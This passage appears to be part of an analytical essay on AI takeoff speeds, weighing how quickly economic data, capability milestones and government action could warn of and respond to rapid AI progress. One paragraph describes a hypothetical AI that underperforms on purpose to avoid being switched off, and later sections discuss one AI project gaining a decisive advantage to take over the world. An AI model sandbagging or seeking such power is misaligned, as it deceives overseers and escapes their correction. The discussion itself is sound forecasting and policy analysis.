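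Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose measuring living standards using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The financier Nathan Rothschild died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth, and new goods such as medicines would have helped him more than a larger quantity of existing ones. This may be a better measure of prosperity than GDP, but it would reveal little about how close AI was to becoming dangerous.

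The clearest advantage of capability milestones is their timing. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. If so, the 20% milestone would come well before the danger. He was less sure of the economic signal, giving about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to output by the time it could disempower humanity. Even $3 trillion is under 3% of world output, far from a doubling. Metaculus forecasters expected 25% growth to come some years after AGI.

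Davidson's milestone concerns what AI could do within a year if organisations tried, and its weakness is that nobody can determine this from what AI does now. By his conversion, automating 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. The latest annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, $131 billion together, corresponds to about a quarter of 1%. But customers presumably get more value from AI than they pay for, and many firms have not yet reorganised their work around it, so the share AI could readily automate must be higher. Davidson acknowledges in the *Takeoff speeds report* that most of his capability measures are not straightforward to measure.

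Greenblatt starts from a narrower measure with the same difficulty, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported. Such self-reports are unreliable, and more output from each person does not have the same effect as more people when experiments compete for computing power. The reported gain therefore may not mean that AI already has the effect of tripling research labour, as a literal reading might suggest. A company could get a better estimate by giving similar projects to teams with and without its best AI, but few would want to slow down half of their researchers for the test.

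An Automated Coder is easier to recognise, because a company could see whether a project kept going with no human programmers, but the evidence would still be private. A company has reason to announce the milestone early if it wants to attract investors, or late if it fears regulation. Outside testers can examine released models, but the systems that matter most to the start of a takeoff may be ones a company keeps for its own research. Inspectors with access to those systems and to records of how staff use them could check the company's claim, which would give people an earlier signal than any output series.

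That signal would still leave an uncertain amount of time. If inspectors confirmed, on the day it happened, that AI could automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks, Davidson's probabilities would imply a one in four chance that AI would be able to automate the rest within a year.

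## From signal to response: how much of the interval could be used

A warning is useful only if people can act on it in time. If the warning comes from output, statisticians first have to publish the figures. Economists then have to recognise that growth has changed and that AI is the cause, governments have to agree on a response, and someone has to carry it out. Each step takes some of the time left after the four-year doubling.

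### How soon the figures appear

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes its first estimate of a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends and revises it in each of the next two months. China's statistics office takes less than three weeks and Britain's about six. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, takes ten or eleven weeks to publish a growth rate, based on national figures, for the G20 economies, which produce roughly 85% of world output.

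Annual world figures take longer to appear. The International Monetary Fund gives a first estimate of a calendar year's growth in the following January and a fuller one in April. The World Bank usually adds the year to its main database around the middle of the next year. Someone following the G20 figures would see a change about three months after the quarter in which it happened, while someone relying on the World Bank's annual total could wait a year and a half.

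Ordinary revisions to growth estimates wouldn't hide an acceleration to 19% world growth. The estimate of American quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, typically changes by about half a percentage point between the first and third estimates, and by a little over one point in later revisions.

But the first figures can be much further off when something unusual is happening. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2008 was that American output shrank at an annual rate of 3.8%, and later revisions raised that to more than 8%. In March 2016 Ireland's statistics office reported growth of 7.8% for 2015. In July it raised the figure to 26.3%, mainly because multinational companies had moved valuable assets such as patents into the country.

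### Recognising an acceleration and its cause

Economists rightly treated the Irish figure as an accounting oddity, not as evidence that living standards had jumped by a quarter. They would be just as suspicious of a first report of 20% growth in world output, especially if much of the growth came from a few technology companies whose output is hard to value.

Recognition takes time even when the figures are good. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body whose committee dates American recessions, announced on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. In 2020, when the collapse was obvious, it took only about four months. Both recessions were a familiar kind of event in a well-measured economy. The committee also doesn't have to name a recession's cause, whereas the cause is what people would argue about in an AI takeoff.

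*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates how people might recognize AI progress late even if it is steady. In its example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but hardly anyone would have treated the first improvement as a warning.

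The essay also describes how the signal could weaken as the danger grows. An AI that plans to act against people, and expects them to switch it off if they learn how capable it is, has a reason to underperform until it is strong enough. Growth would meanwhile be lower than the AI's abilities allowed, and an observer might take the disappointing figures as evidence that the boom was ending.

### The two timelines

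Two smooth curves from earlier give a range for the time available. On the hyperbola with β = 1, four years remain between the end of the four-year doubling and the point where output would become infinite. In the boundary case, where β = 2 and the takeoff only just passes the four-year test, sixteen months remain. Noticing the acceleration halfway through the four-year doubling adds two years in either case.

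Suppose publication takes three months and recognition takes four, as quick as the 2020 recession announcement. The time needed to agree and act depends on the kind of response.

Covid is an example of a fast response. China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, and by the end of March governments across the world had closed schools and businesses. That took three months, and governments mostly relied on powers they already had.

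The European Union's AI Act is an example of a slow response. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, began in August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

| When people could first notice the signal | Time left at that point | Time left after emergency action | Time left after a law at the AI Act's pace |
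|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, end of the doubling | 4 years | 3 years 2 months | None (22 months too late) |
| β = 1, halfway | 6 years | 5 years 2 months | 2 months |
| Boundary case, end of the doubling | 16 months | 6 months | None (4½ years too late) |
| Boundary case, halfway | 3 years 4 months | 2 years 6 months | None (2½ years too late) |

The last two columns deduct the seven months for publication and recognition as well as the response itself. They are still generous, because they count all the time until output becomes infinite. If people notice at the end of the four-year doubling and the response has to be in place before the first one-year doubling begins, emergency action on the β = 1 curve is ready fourteen months early. In the boundary case it is ten months late, when the one-year doubling is nearly over.

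New legislation passed on the European schedule is useless in three of the four cases and nearly useless in the other. Even the emergency response depends on people knowing what to do once they recognise the problem. In the most abrupt takeoff that the test allows, an overnight explosion follows the minimum twelve months, so the same ten-month delay would leave two months.

An observer could realistically notice the takeoff halfway through the interval on either curve. World output would have grown in the previous year by 17% if β were 1 and by 14% in the boundary case, both far above anything in the modern record. But less time would remain in the boundary case, even though growth is lower. To tell the curves apart, an observer has to know how quickly the growth rate is rising, and small errors in the data greatly affect that estimate.

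In the boundary case, growth rises from 11% to 14% over the two years before the halfway point. If statisticians had estimated the earlier year's growth at 12%, the same calculation would suggest almost six years left instead of the true three years and four months. An error of one percentage point, too small to cast doubt on the boom, would make a government think it had nearly twice as long to respond as it really did.

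### Agreeing on the response in advance

Governments could save time by deciding in advance what to do if growth crosses some threshold. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed in their exchange that a year of 10% world growth could be evidence for slow takeoff, so 10% is a natural candidate. At the end of the first such year, ten years remain on the hyperbola with β = 1, and four years and nine months remain in the boundary case. A government that started drafting a law only then, and moved at the AI Act's pace, would finish in time on the first curve but about a year too late on the second. If the law were already in force, the government could act as soon as the growth figures appeared.

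A threshold gives less warning if AI starts as a small sector and then overtakes the rest of the economy. If AI output triples each year, the first year of 10% growth ends only about two years before the one-year doubling begins. If output jumps overnight, no threshold gives any warning.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a broader case for acting early. It argues that new challenges would arrive far faster than existing institutions were designed to handle, leaving no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Superintelligent AI that shared human aims could solve some of these challenges, but others would arrive before such AI existed. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people start on them before the explosion.

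People can start early because some warnings come from evidence other than output. The Commission proposed the AI Act a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, when the world economy was growing at ordinary rates. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the bill. Also before growth had changed, Anthropic published an account of how much of its code AI now writes, and the public learned that one of its models had found thousands of software flaws. Anyone who responds to such evidence can get through the slow years of lawmaking before the four-year doubling begins.

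Such evidence is easier to dispute. A sceptic can say that a test was unrealistic or that a company is advertising its product, whereas a doubling of world output would be hard to explain away. Governments that wait for the more convincing evidence will have less time to act, but if they act on the earlier evidence, they will sometimes respond to things that turn out not to matter.

### What a month is worth

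This section has so far treated every month as equal, however fast the economy was growing. Christiano holds that when everything is moving much faster, a twelve-month lead would resemble a thirty-year lead today. If that also applies to the people trying to make AI safe, sixteen months could be a long time, because AI would help them and they could run experiments that now take years.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world. He accepted Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster but questioned whether everything would speed up together. He argued that on several occasions in the last three centuries, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.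 At 10 to 100 times the speed, the necessary lead shrinks to between about four months and three years.

Companies already manage leads of that length. Kokotajlo expected them to last because leaks and spying would become only slightly faster, as the people with the secrets would still be humans working in companies and governments. A stolen secret also can't always be used right away. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo imagined the leading AI companies "going quiet" early in the takeoff and keeping their discoveries to themselves. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

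He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had made a mistake in this argument by confusing leads in ideas with leads in time. If two identical cars accelerate along a slip road, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind pushing both cars equally, the gap in time shrinks. Similarly, if a project gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, its lead in months will shrink as research everywhere speeds up. Holding a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

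The correction weakens the case for a takeover by one project, but it doesn't make institutions any faster. In the comments on the *Review*, one reader suggested that the social side of progress, including the ways secrets leak, might lag behind the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations, but he wasn't sure it would be enough to offset shrinking leads.

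By the same reasoning, a constant delay becomes a bigger problem for governments over time. Suppose officials always rely on economic data that are seven months old. On the hyperbola with β = 1, actual output is 15% larger than in their data when four years remain, 58% larger when one year remains, and more than three times as large when three months remain. The delay would be longer if the most important changes took place inside a company that had stopped sharing information.

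How much Christiano's conversion helps therefore depends on the response. Suppose a safety measure needs three years of research at today's pace, followed by two years of rule-making. If research becomes thirty times faster and rule-making doesn't, the research takes about five weeks, but the whole process still takes more than two years. Amdahl's law applies again here, because the legislature limits the overall speed-up. A company that could adopt the measure on its own authority would gain nearly all of the speed-up. This is a reason to expect the useful responses in a fast-moving takeoff to come from developers, or from officials who already have the power to give them orders.

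AI could speed up some of the government's work too. Statisticians could estimate output from payments and electricity use within days, and officials could use AI to draft rules or inspect laboratories. It is less clear how AI would help countries with opposing interests reach an agreement, and many of the proposed responses require one.

### Whether alarm produces the right response

Even prompt action may do little good. Christiano expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world where people were already alarmed. Yudkowsky replied in their exchange that the world was alarmed about Covid too, yet regulators still moved slowly and rich countries weren't rushing to build more vaccine factories once they had supplies for themselves. He wrote that people worried about AI like to imagine some dramatic event will make governments consider all the policies they favour. But governments react in their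 own ways, he argued, and politicians don't even discuss the measures those people would take at once.

He also doubted that a smaller warning would bring a proportionate response. He argued that if a terrorist had flown a small plane into a building and killed a hundred people before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the world wouldn't have reacted a tenth as strongly as it did to those attacks. If he is right, growth of 10% or 15% might draw much comment but almost no action. The alarm might also be mostly private. He described a world in which people nervously wonder whether he was right, but nobody says so in public.

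Covid supports only part of this argument. Governments closed much of the world economy within weeks, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine eleven months after the first reports, although vaccines had usually taken many years. So alarm can produce very fast action. Yudkowsky would count nearly all of those eleven months as "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". Some of that time went on trials that showed the vaccine worked, which isn't just bureaucracy, but manufacturing and approval did take longer than the design.

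Governments would probably respond less well to a warning about AI than they did to Covid. They had dealt with epidemics before, and most people agreed that the virus was bad. In an AI boom, the technology that frightened people would also be making many of them richer, and a country that held back would worry that others wouldn't. Yudkowsky also expects that operators who saw the danger and stopped would fail to make their system safe, and that someone else would then go ahead. On that view, more time doesn't help unless people can use it to stop everyone.

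### The word "slow"

People may also waste the interval because they misunderstand how long it is. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, complains about this in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. He used to assume that a "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time. Christiano, who he thinks popularised the term, happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and a later one, which made the two easy to confuse. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be quicker on average than a sharp one, because AI would be helping to build better AI all along, whereas in a sharp takeoff people don't seriously apply AI to AI research until near the end.

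He thinks the confusion has already wasted a lot of time in online arguments, and he worries more about policymakers who are just beginning to follow the subject. That worry is reasonable, because an official who hears that takeoff will be slow might well think the AI Act's timetable is fast enough.

Other writers make the same point. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer and compares the progress he describes to the slope of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but which nobody would want to ski down. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats speed and continuity as separate questions. But it still calls a takeoff slow if AI improves gradually over months or years, a pace Bostrom would have called moderate.

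Raemon proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history and are harder to mishear as "short". He would accept "continuous" and "discontinuous" but doubts people will keep using words with so many syllables.

None of these pairs could simply replace "slow" and "fast" in the four-year test. A hyperbola with β = 3 fails the test even though it is perfectly smooth, and the late surge passes despite growth jumping from 3% to 83% from one year to the next. The new words would stop people from expecting a slow takeoff to last decades, but they would wrongly suggest that the test measures smoothness.

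One reader replied to Raemon that they had never shared his confusion, because they took "fast" to refer to the slope of the curve. They still agreed that the term should be dropped, since people had come to hear "slow takeoff" as a reason for optimism. The reader suggested describing the prediction itself, with a phrase like "slow doubling before faster doubling", or using two pairs of words, "rapid" or "gradual" for the takeoff and "soon" or "late" for when it starts. The first suggestion is closest to Christiano's sentence, though the reader doubted that any accurate description would be short enough to catch on.
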